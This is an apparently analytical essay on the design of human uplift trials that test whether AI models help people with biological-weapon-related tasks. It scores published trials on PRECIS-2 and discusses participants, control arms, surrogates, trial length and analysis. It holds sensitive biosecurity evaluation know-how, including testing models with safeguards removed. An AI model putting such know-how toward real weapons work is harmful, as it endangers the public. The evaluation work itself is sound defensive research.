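The table covers the Mythos Preview virology trial and the Mythos 5.1 crop exercise. The virology trial concerned a known virus, so its reference user comes from CB-1 and is someone with a science degree and access to a public model with safeguards. The reference user for the crop exercise comes from CB-2 and is a well-resourced team of trained biologists with the same kind of access but no world-leading specialist.

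| Item | Virology protocol trial | Crop exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 2, better: PhD-level biologists | 3: trained biologists, some of them specialists |
| Recruitment | Blank: not reported | Blank: not reported |
| Setting | Blank: not reported | Blank: not reported |
| Organisation | Blank: human help not reported | 4: AI experts, whom such a team could hire |
| Flexibility of delivery | 1, better: no safeguards, plus research tools | 1, better: no safeguards, plus research tools |
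| Flexibility of adherence | Blank: rules on using the AI not reported | Blank: rules on using the AI not reported |
| Follow-up | 1, worse: 16 hours over three days | 1, worse: 16 hours |
| Primary outcome | 1: graded protocol | 1: graded plan for a defensive task |
| Primary analysis | Blank: dropouts not reported | Blank: dropouts not reported |
| Comparator | 3, worse: internet without AI | 1: no group without AI |

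Half of the items for the virology trial are blank. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the parts of the rubric that could help an attacker. But it could safely publish how it recruited participants and assigned them to groups, and how many dropped out. Developers sometimes withhold results as well. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and, less often, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 described tests without giving the results.

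### Why developers choose favourable conditions

The items that can be scored are mostly explanatory, partly because of deadlines. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on an earlier version of the model because trials with people take longer than automated tests. It then used the automated tests to argue that the earlier and final versions were about equally capable. Security is probably another reason, since a developer would be reluctant to give an unreleased model without safeguards to 150 strangers working at home.

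Anthropic's thresholds also call for favourable conditions because they concern what a model *can* enable, the question Thorpe and colleagues assigned to explanatory trials. Skilled participants are more likely than novices to reach the difficult steps where a better model might make a difference. As in OpenAI's trial with experts, removing the safeguards shows what they need to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the unrestricted model is therefore relevant to both products, but it overstates the help a Fable user could get if the safeguards work.

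Several things suggest that the trials did not show the most that people could do with the models. Sixteen hours is far less time than a determined attacker would spend. The agent did at least as well alone as people did with the same model, so the participants may have added little of their own. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported significant problems with the software, not all of them due to the model. This evidence weakens any argument by a developer that if biologists with doctorates and an unrestricted model fail, attackers with less training and a restricted model will fail too.

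Removing a model's safeguards can make it less useful. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspected that this version was more prone than the ordinary one to some errors of judgement, such as overstating what a design could achieve. Using the helpful-only version, which should have given the model its best chance, may therefore have lowered its performance in some respects.

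These results also don't predict what attackers will do. Participants wrote plans that nobody carried out, and Anthropic warns that experts would find it difficult to follow even a perfect virology protocol. The samples were small, so a wide range of effects remains possible. Without details of recruitment and dropouts, outsiders can't judge which attackers the participants resemble.

### Release schedules and the case for expert trials

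Luca Righetti drew five lessons for METR from helping to run Active Site's laboratory trial. The most relevant to developers is that long trials do not fit into release schedules. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but participants in Active Site's trial worked for eight weeks, during which developers launched four new frontier models.

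Recent releases have left little time for trials beforehand. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to test its ability to do AI research. METR (2026) dated its observations of Mythos 5.2 September 23, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. An eight-week trial that began that day would have ended nine days after the release.

Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps two a year, that test several models at once. Their results would show whether the quick tests developers run before each release reliably indicate what people can do with a model. If a trial found a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. Righetti notes that this works only if the decision to release can be reversed and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. It would not work for models that people can download.

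Even for other models, the wait could be long. If an eight-week trial began every six months, a model released just after one started might be in use for about eight months before the next trial finished. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 only seven weeks apart, so the results would often be about models that had already been replaced. Righetti suggests that a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people as new models appear, could help when decision-makers need constant evidence.

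Skilled staff are scarcer than money for these trials. Active Site's trial required more than a year of dedicated work from a team of four, including pilot tests and ethical approval. AI companies could share the cost, and once a team has recruited participants, it can easily give them another model. But if every participant can use every model, the trial can't show which one helped.

Righetti also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. Outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial run when the model is released would miss those tools. Righetti wants researchers to publish their full methods and record predictions in advance. A developer could likewise state before each trial what result would cross its threshold, which would answer Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2.

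Companies should also build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because developing good filters probably takes months. Using the filters early gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless scientific questions. Anthropic took this approach with CB-1, adding protections without waiting for proof that its models had crossed the threshold.

Righetti's last lesson, mentioned earlier, is to run trials with experts, and Anthropic's results illustrate why they are needed. In the Mythos Preview trials, no biologist without weapons or defence expertise produced a plan free of critical flaws, but specialists who red-teamed the model consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. But it acknowledged that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without AI, so the specialists'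 plans don't show how much the model contributed.

Researchers could measure how much AI helps specialists by including a control arm of specialists who work without it, but the trial would have to be large. If half of the control arm succeeded, the trial would need about 390 people in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent with AI. Few fields relevant to biological weapons have that many specialists willing to take part. Researchers would probably have to measure something more sensitive than success or failure, such as the time taken or the number of critical errors, or have each specialist complete comparable tasks with and without AI in random order.

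## Choosing participants and deciding how they may use the AI

The table below collects the scores from the sections on individual trials. A dash marks an item that could not be scored from the published details. Each column has its own reference user, so equal scores do not mean equal conditions. For instance, RAND and Scale AI both have a 4 for organisation, but RAND's reference user is a small group and Scale AI's is a lone novice.

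| Item | RAND | OpenAI (experts) | Meta (novices) | Los Alamos | Active Site | Scale AI | Amazon | Anthropic (virology) | Anthropic (crops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Recruitment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Setting | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Organisation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Flexibility of delivery | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
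| Flexibility of adherence | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Follow-up | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary outcome | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary analysis | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Comparator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 (writing), 1 (revising) | 3 | 1 |

In *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, which scored an Irish smoking cessation trial, the first three domains describe who takes part and where, the next three describe the intervention, and the last three describe the data. In the first six rows, the uplift trials are most alike on recruitment, where every score is 1, and adherence, where every score is 4 or 5. The scores on setting, organisation and delivery range from 1 to 4.

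### Proxies for attackers

Researchers can't recruit people who intend to carry out an attack, so every participant in these trials is a proxy. Researchers can do little to change the recruitment score, but they can decide which proxies to admit.

Researchers sometimes can't afford to recruit the people of interest, even when those people are law-abiding. Expert E, one of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed, used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers also sometimes prefer a hand-picked sample, even though it is smaller or less representative, because its results vary less and fewer people drop out.

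A broad sample resembles the many people who could ask a chatbot something dangerous. But most of them would give up early, so a trial with such a sample provides little evidence about the few who would persist.

Medical investigators can restrict a trial to selected patients in two ways. The first is enrichment, which means choosing patients in whom an effect is most likely to show. They may choose patients at high risk of a heart attack, so that there are enough heart attacks to count (prognostic enrichment), or patients whose biology suggests that they will respond to the drug (predictive enrichment). The second is a run-in period before randomization, during which every candidate takes the drug or a placebo. The investigators then drop anyone who forgets the tablets or can't tolerate them. Since these people leave before randomization, the arms remain comparable, but the result applies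 only to the kind of patient who remains after the run-in.

Both methods normally lower a trial's score for eligibility, as Lipman and colleagues note for the exclusion of people who are not at high risk. In an uplift trial, they can raise it. For example, if the reference user is a patient person with a talent for laboratory work, an aptitude test and two weeks of tedious practice would make the sample more like that user. The threat model has to specify these traits in advance, or researchers could justify almost any selection afterwards.

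Active Site's trial might have benefited from a run-in, because 25 of its 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions after randomization. Its data also show that one kind of enrichment can occur without the other. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people with higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning tended to do better at cell culture, by a similar factor in both arms (odds ratios of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it). The trial found no sign that AI helped high scorers more than others. Selecting people for reasoning ability would therefore probably have produced more successes to compare without making the AI's effect larger.

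### When only the ablest gain

An average can hide large gains for a few people, as noted earlier, but choosing participants carefully can reveal them. Suppose that 5 per cent of people are unusually able, and that AI raises their chance of success at some task from 20 to 60 per cent. Everyone else succeeds 2 per cent of the time, with or without AI. The average uplift is

0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0 = 2 percentage points

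Now suppose the researchers first give applicants a short test, which 80 per cent of the able people and 10 per cent of the others pass. The last row of the table gives the total number of participants, across both arms, needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the uplift at the usual significance threshold.

| | All applicants | Those who pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are unusually able | 5% | 30% |
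| Success without AI | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Success with AI | 4.9% | 19.2% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 12 points |
| Participants needed | about 2,940 | about 255 |

The researchers would have to test about 1,900 applicants to find 255 who pass. Testing them would still save money if the trial itself is expensive. At Active Site's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, the trial would cost about $3 million plus the cost of the tests, instead of $36 million.

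The 12 points do not apply to the public. Only 13.5 per cent of people pass the test, and they account for 1.6 of the original two points. The other 0.4 comes from able people who fail it, and the smaller trial provides no information about them.

The bigger danger is that researchers select for the wrong trait. If the people who gain most are those who know how to question an AI model, a sample chosen for knowledge of biology might contain a smaller share of them than the public does. Until researchers know which traits matter, it would be safer to recruit extra people with each of several plausible traits and report their results separately. Amazon's upper limit on training instead excluded the people with the most knowledge.

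For a release decision, a null result would be more reassuring if the participants were able and persistent, since a null result among people who had little chance of success proves little. A forecast of harm requires a broad sample, or separate results for each type of person weighted by how many of that type are likely to attempt misuse, though nobody knows those numbers well.

### Which model, and which version of it

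Scale AI and Active Site let participants choose among many models, while OpenAI, Los Alamos, Amazon and Anthropic's virology trial gave each participant one. Free choice measures the effect of access to all the available models, including participants' skill at picking the right one. Assigning a single model shows what that model contributes, but participants who get a refusal or a poor answer can't switch to another.

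A model may change even when researchers intend to use the same version throughout a study. Expert N, who was planning a cybersecurity study, told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Researchers may not know that such an update has happened.

How much a model update harms a trial depends on whether it reaches everyone at the same point in their work. Active Site randomized all its participants in one batch and ran both arms on the same dates. Everyone in the AI arm got new models at the same time, the last of them four days before the end. The comparison with the control arm was still fair, but it measured the effect of eight weeks' access to a changing set of models. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Scale AI's data collection, but Zhang and colleagues report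 that only 11 per cent of participants used it and that it had no significant effect on the results.

A trial that enrols people gradually is more vulnerable to model updates. For example, a model might give an uplift of ten percentage points until an update makes it refuse the relevant questions, and none afterwards. If half the participants finish before the update, the trial will find an uplift of about five points, which is wrong for both versions.

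*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed. If the model runs on a company's servers, researchers need the company's help to do this. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to guarantee a stable version for the length of a study, label every version clearly and give researchers access to stored copies. Downloadable models are easier to keep fixed because researchers can store their own copy.

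Safeguards raise a similar choice, and a trial with three arms can measure a model's effect with and without them. Anthropic appears to have tried this in 2024. The summary of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a three-arm Anthropic trial of 30 experts that used Claude 3 in both its ordinary and helpful-only forms. The trial found no significant uplift, but if each arm had ten people, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

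A developer deciding whether to release a model should use the planned release version throughout the study and test it both with and without safeguards. To forecast harm, researchers should let participants use any public model, including downloadable ones, and add new models as they appear.

### Voluntary or required use

Every trial with a score for adherence left people largely free to decide how much to use the AI. Such a trial measures the effect of having access. Requiring people to use the AI would bring the result closer to the effect of using it. If access has no effect on people who don't use it, the two are related by

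effect of access = effect of use × (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

where the effect of use is the average for people who use AI only because the trial gives them access.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed tasks from software projects they already worked on. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI.

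Screen recordings show that the programmers used no AI in 16.4 per cent of the tasks where it was allowed, and broke the no-AI rule in three of 54 recordings. They therefore used AI in about 84 per cent of tasks where it was allowed and 6 per cent where it was not. Dividing the 19 per cent increase in task time by the difference, 0.78, suggests that *using* AI lengthened a task by roughly 24 per cent. The figure is approximate because the recordings covered only some of the tasks and percentage changes in time do not combine exactly like this.

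Voluntary use in a trial can still differ from ordinary use. Some of the programmers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, although it slowed them down about as much as it did the others. Requiring participants to use AI would increase this difference, because they couldn't abandon a tool that was wasting their time, as a real attacker could. But a requirement might also reveal that a model helps people who would otherwise have given up on it after one bad answer.

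A reasonable compromise before a model's release is to require participants to try the AI seriously at each stage of the task, then let them decide whether to keep using it. Researchers who want to forecast harm should leave use entirely voluntary, because some attackers will ignore AI or use it badly.

### Training, coaching and equipment

Only participants with access to AI benefit directly from training in how to use it, and even they may ignore the training. Many people in the AI arm of Active Site's trial never used the image-analysis tools that their training covered. METR's programmers also had live training, and Becker and colleagues checked that each of them could use Cursor, an AI code editor that only 44 per cent had used before. AI slowed those with previous experience of Cursor about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.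 In Active Site's trial, previous experience with AI made no clear difference to AI's effect on cell culture (P = 0.12).

Skill with AI may still matter. Both trials were too small to compare subgroups reliably, and Scale AI's novices often scored lower than the models did on their own, so more skilled users could have gained more. The results suggest that hours of training are a poor measure of skill. Testing people at the end of training would be more informative.

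The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest other ways to deal with differences in skill. Randomizing separately among experienced and inexperienced users balances the arms without changing who takes part. Admitting only skilled users, or training everyone, changes the population the result applies to. Adjusting for skill in the analysis works only if the investigators have measured it well.

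Technical coaching helps both arms and, as at Los Alamos, may hide some of the uplift. Supplying equipment also helps both arms, but it removes a stage at which AI might have made a difference. If an attacker must obtain materials and then use them successfully, and AI improves the chances of both, a trial that supplies the materials misses the first improvement.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | Risk ratio |
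|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the materials | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |
| Using them successfully | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Both stages | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |

A trial that supplies the materials measures only the second row. It overstates the overall uplift as five percentage points instead of four, but halves the risk ratio. Scale AI's longest task had a similar limitation, because all participants received the key scientific paper.

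Researchers choose the setting partly for its equipment, since novices can't grow cells at home, and partly for security. Supervised rooms also make it easier to stop the control arm from using AI. Before a release, developers have good reasons to accept a low setting score and to supply equipment and AI training so that unrelated obstacles do not hide what the model can do. They should add an expert coach only if the threat model includes one. In a forecast, participants should have no more help than the reference user could find, and researchers should estimate separately how AI affects the user's chance of obtaining further help.

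### What the control arm may use

Because search engines now show AI summaries, "the internet without AI" has become an artificial condition that researchers must enforce. Scale AI told its control arm to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries, whereas METR let the programmers in its study keep using search engines even if those relied on AI.

Expert P told Paskov and colleagues that the control arm always has *some* technology. Programmers had autocomplete long before chatbots, so a trial of a coding assistant measures its advantage over autocomplete. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control, the comparison group within one trial, from a baseline, a reference point for comparing results across trials or over time. Some of the researchers want the field to agree on standard sets of tools for both.

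The choice of control arm can determine the conclusion. Suppose 14 per cent of people succeed with a new model, 12 per cent with models that are already public, 7 per cent with ordinary search including AI summaries, and 5 per cent with no AI. The new model's uplift is then two percentage points over public models, seven over search, and nine over no AI.

The two-point figure suits deciding whether to release the new model, and the nine-point figure suits forecasting how much AI has raised the risk overall. But a control arm without any AI will become harder to recruit.

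### People who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the figures unreliable, and probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing.

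A growing share of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It says its pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed too, but the trial can't show how much, because attitudes to AI changed over the same period.

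In a misuse trial the researchers normally choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold any, but people can still refuse to join. If half of a population relies heavily on AI and would gain 20 percentage points from it, while the other half would gain five, the average gain is 12.5 points. If four in five of the heavy users refuse to join because they might be put in the control arm, and everyone else joins, the average gain among participants is 7.5 points. Randomization can't correct this, because the people who refused were never randomized.

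METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, set tasks, and randomizing people instead of tasks. Randomizing people stops them from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects it to deter more people from joining because they might have to work without AI for the whole trial. Most misuse trials already use set tasks and randomize people, so higher pay is the main remedy left. They could also let the control arm use an older model. Fewer people would object to this than to having no AI, and it is the better comparison for a release decision.

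### Contamination and expectations

Expert A noted that patients in the control arm of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas almost anyone can open a chatbot. If participants in the control arm use AI themselves, this is called contamination. Spillover can also occur, when people with AI pass on what they have learned to people without it.

Active Site guarded against both by putting the two arms in separate spaces and blocking messages. The four people in the control arm who admitted to using AI did so in at most a quarter of their sessions. This amounts to about 1 per cent of the control arm's sessions. Others may have used it without admitting it. METR's screen recordings are better evidence of compliance, although some people might find being recorded intrusive enough to change how they work.

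When participants are bound to talk to one another, as in a class, researchers can randomize whole groups. This reduces spillover but makes the trial less precise, because people in the same group tend to be alike. If the correlation between members of a group is 0.05, then 200 people in ten groups of 20 provide as much information as

200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 103

people randomized individually.

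Participants also know which arm they are in, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, and people without it may become discouraged. METR's first trial shows that strong expectations do not guarantee a better result. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken longer with AI than without it. In Active Site's trial, both arms reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, so there is little sign that people without AI stopped trying.

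Amazon gave its model a false name, "FarSite", which hid the developer's identity but not the fact that participants were using AI. A developer comparing a new model with an older one could also give both arms the same interface and not tell participants which model they have. Some would guess, but expectations would be more alike across the two arms. This design would suit a trial meant to inform a release decision. There is less reason to remove the influence of expectations when forecasting harm, because real attackers would have them too. For example, someone who wrongly believes that AI can make up for a lack of training might attempt an attack they would not otherwise have started.

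## Choosing outcomes, duration and analysis

None of the trials scored above 3 on PRECIS-2 for primary outcome or follow-up, because they measured stand-ins for harm over much less time than an attacker might spend. Most of the trials with a score for primary analysis scored higher on it, because they analyzed all participants in their assigned groups.

### How far each outcome is from harm

Every outcome in these trials is a surrogate, but some leave out much more of an attack than others. The table lists the outcomes in order, starting with those furthest from an attack.

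| Outcome | Trials | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to set questions | Scale AI | Noticing the problem, making a plan and carrying it out |
| Graded plan or protocol | RAND, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic | Carrying out the plan and finding out whether the graders were right |
| One practical task | Los Alamos, Meta | All the other tasks, and any real target |
| Several practical tasks | Active Site | Joining the tasks together, obtaining materials and causing harm |
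| A complete but harmless workflow | None | Working with a dangerous agent and using it |

Success is rarer and trials are more expensive towards the bottom of the table. A distant surrogate that reliably predicts the real result is more useful than one that is closer to that result but doesn't reliably predict it.

### What makes a surrogate trustworthy

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes instead of waiting for strokes to occur. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, explain that, among individual patients, a good surrogate must be strongly associated with the outcome that matters. Across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must also predict its effect on that outcome.

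Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate outcome. An analysis of 123 drug trials with over 600,000 participants found that larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Many surrogates have much weaker support. In a review of cancer trials, the treatment's effect on the surrogate correlated only weakly with its effect on survival for 52 per cent of the surrogates, and strongly for 23 per cent.

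A trial of heart drugs shows what can happen when a surrogate meets only the condition about individual patients. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave one of these drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the organizers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats.

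Uplift researchers can test part of this. Suppose they ask people for a written plan and then have them carry it out in a laboratory, with these invented results:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a good plan | 20% | 60% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory after a good plan | 30% | 13% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory after a poor plan | 5% | 5% |
| Succeeded overall | 10% | 10% |

In both arms, people with good plans do better in the laboratory. But AI triples the share of good plans without increasing the number of successes. Some people who write a good plan with AI don't understand it, whereas those who write one unaided usually do. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that the relationship between a surrogate and the true outcome should be the same in both arms of a trial. Here the relationship clearly differs between the arms, and the researchers could discover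 this without doing anything dangerous.

The condition about treatment effects is much harder to check, because doing so requires many trials that measure both outcomes. So far the evidence is little more than the contrast between Scale AI's and Active Site's results, which came from different participants and tasks. No researcher can check the last link, which is whether results on a harmless workflow predict real harm.

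Manyara and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works in one setting may fail in another. A written plan might predict laboratory success well among trained biologists but badly among novices. It might also become a better predictor as models make fewer mistakes. Their checklist for trial reports includes stating in the abstract that the primary outcome is a surrogate, naming the outcome it stands for, and giving the evidence connecting the two later in the report. Reports of uplift trials could easily do the same.

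### Other routes to the same harm

A trial can choose a good surrogate for one method of attack and still miss the method AI helps with most. Expert A told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the pathways to study anything at all, but that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

Suppose an attacker can choose between two routes. Without AI, 4 per cent of people succeed by route A and 1 per cent by route B. AI makes no difference to route A but raises the success rate for route B to 10 per cent. A trial of route A would find no uplift, although AI raises the chance of success from 4 to 10 per cent for an attacker who takes the better route in each case.

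A positive result can mislead in a similar way. If AI raised route B's success rate from 1 to 3 per cent, a trial of that route would show a threefold increase. But a well-informed attacker would still choose route A and gain nothing from AI.

Researchers could let participants choose their own route, but the results would be harder to compare and the work harder to keep safe. They could also test a step that every known route requires. If hardly anyone can complete that step even with AI, few people can complete any of those routes, at least under the trial's conditions. Expert A also suggested asking specialists and decision-makers before a trial how well its tasks represent the real threat, and recording what they think different results would imply. That would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards by calling the tasks unrealistic.

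### How long a trial should last

Nobody knows how long a future attacker would work on a plan. Aum Shinrikyo pursued biological weapons for several years in the 1990s. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, and ten hours a week for six months is about 260. The table compares the time limits in the trials with the full-time year.

| Trial | Maximum time per person | Share of 2,000 hours |
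|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 hour with AI | under 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 5 hours | 0.3% |
| Amazon | 6 or 10 hours | 0.3% or 0.5% |
| Scale AI | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 16 hours | 0.8% |
| Los Alamos | Two attempts of about three days | about 2% |
| RAND | 80 hours | 4% |
| Active Site | 156 hours | 8% |

The percentages understate the trials' effective length because each trial covered only part of an attack, and a task such as answering one virology question should not take a year. But even Active Site's participants had less time than a patient hobbyist would have.

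Short trials miss people who succeed by persisting. Among those who succeeded at growing human cells in Active Site's trial, the median person needed three attempts with AI and four without it. In a trial that allowed only one attempt, most of these people would have failed. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, half of the AI arm had succeeded at this task after 31 days, and half of the internet arm after 45 days. A four-week trial would have ended before half of either arm had succeeded.

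A trial's length can also change the uplift it measures. Suppose people without AI have a 5 per cent chance of finishing a task each week, and AI doubles it to 10 per cent.

| Length of trial | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 14 weeks | 51% | 77% | 26 points |
| 60 weeks | 95% | almost 100% | 4 points |

The AI helps equally every week, but the measured uplift rises and then falls as nearly everyone finishes. This AI would mainly let an attacker with unlimited time attack sooner, but it would greatly improve the chance of success for one who might give up or be arrested within months.

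In long trials, more participants drop out, and Paskov and colleagues note that models have more time to change and people in the control arm have more time to use AI. The results also arrive late. Active Site published its results six months after its trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

Researchers can learn more from a long trial by reporting uplift after, for example, a day, a week and a month. If uplift is still growing at the end, the final figure is probably too low for a more patient attacker. Reports should at least state the time limit. Expert D complained that developers' documents often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan.

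### Deciding which effect to estimate

Two analysts can get different answers from the same data because they are estimating different effects. An estimand is a precise statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the people, the treatments, the outcome, how to summarize the difference, and how to handle people who drop out or break the rules in the analysis.

Active Site's main estimand was the difference between arms in the share of novices who completed all three core tasks, whether or not they stayed to the end or followed the rules. For the time novices took to succeed, Active Site instead aimed to estimate what would have happened if nobody had left early.

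The main estimand calls for an intention-to-treat analysis. Seuc, Peregoudov and colleagues (2013), in *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, describe this analysis as well suited to pragmatic trials, because in everyday practice doctors can prescribe a treatment but can't make patients take it. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* adds that missed treatment complicates an explanatory question about the effect of receiving the treatment, but not a pragmatic one.

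A per-protocol analysis is meant to answer the explanatory question by leaving out people who did not follow the plan, but the people who remain in one arm may differ from those who remain in the other. According to *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance*, such analyses rest on strong assumptions about how comparable these people are.

Suppose 50 of 100 people succeed with AI and 40 of 100 succeed without it. Ten people in the AI arm and 30 in the control arm stop attending because they are doing badly, and none of them would have succeeded had they stayed.

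| | Internet only | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 points |
| Only those who kept attending | 40 of 70 (57%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | −2 points |

If the weakest people in the control arm don't attend, leaving them out of the analysis makes that arm look better, which shrinks AI's apparent effect and can hide real uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes this pattern of dropout but wrongly says it would inflate the apparent effect. In Active Site's trial, the analyses with and without non-attenders gave similar results, and the arms lost almost equal numbers of people.

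Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest removing participants who break the rules, such as members of the control arm who use AI. This could introduce the same bias, because people may be more likely to cheat when they are struggling. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and remove them only in a second analysis, as a check.

A similar bias arises when an outcome exists only for some participants. Seuc and colleagues cite a trial of calcium before pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a condition that only pregnant women can develop. In an uplift trial, researchers can grade only the plans that people finish. Suppose that without AI only the 20 most able people finish, and their plans average 6 points. With AI, those 20 average 7 points, and 20 weaker people also finish, with an average of 3. The average grade falls from 6 to 5 even though AI helped everyone.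 To avoid this, researchers can give unfinished plans the lowest grade or count how many plans reach a set standard.

### The effect on people who take up access

The calculation applied earlier to METR's programmers estimates the effect of using AI better than per-protocol analysis does. It divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in take-up, which is the share of the AI arm that used AI minus the share of the control arm that did.

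Suppose 60 per cent of the AI arm succeed, compared with 48 per cent of the control arm. If 80 per cent of the AI arm use the AI and nobody in the control arm does, the effect is

(60 − 48) ÷ (0.8 − 0) = 15 percentage points

A fifth of the participants in the AI arm never used the AI and gained nothing from it, so the other four-fifths must account for the whole 12-point difference.

Comparing only the users with the whole control arm would overstate the effect, because the users were more able to begin with. If 40 per cent of the non-users succeeded, 65 per cent of the users must have succeeded to make the overall rate 60 per cent. That is 17 points above the control arm's 48 per cent. But the control arm contains the same mixture of people, and its would-be users must have succeeded 50 per cent of the time, so the formula in effect compares 65 with 50 and gives 15 points.

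Seuc and colleagues list five assumptions behind this method. Most of them could fail in an uplift trial.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Researchers assign access at random | Staff assign people according to when they are available |
| One person's access does not affect another person's result | People with AI share what they learn with the control arm |
| Access leads some people to use AI who otherwise would not | Almost everyone in the control arm uses AI anyway |
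| Nobody uses AI only when it is forbidden | A ban provokes a few people into trying it |
| Access makes no difference to people whose use of AI it does not change | The offer of AI makes people more confident even if they never open it |

The result also depends on how "use" is defined. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the method as a check on the intention-to-treat result, and suggests that "use" could mean using the assigned AI tool for more than 80 per cent of tasks. But people who use AI for 70 per cent of their tasks also benefit. If everyone in the AI arm used AI but only half passed the 80 per cent mark, the formula would wrongly double the effect. A looser definition, such as using AI at all, avoids this error but treats someone who asked one question the same as someone who asked hundreds.

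In Active Site's trial, only two people in the AI arm never used the models, and four in the control arm admitted to using AI. The difference in take-up between the arms was therefore about 92 percentage points. Dividing the main result by this difference changes it only from −1.4 to −1.5 points. Low take-up can't explain why the trial found no uplift, though poor use of the models still might.

The result applies only to people who use AI if they have access and don't use it otherwise. *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials* explains that the method treats this as a trait people have before the trial begins. A determined attacker may instead be someone who would find a way to use AI whatever the researchers told them. The trial can't measure AI's effect on such people, because they use it in both arms.

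### Rare successes and milestones

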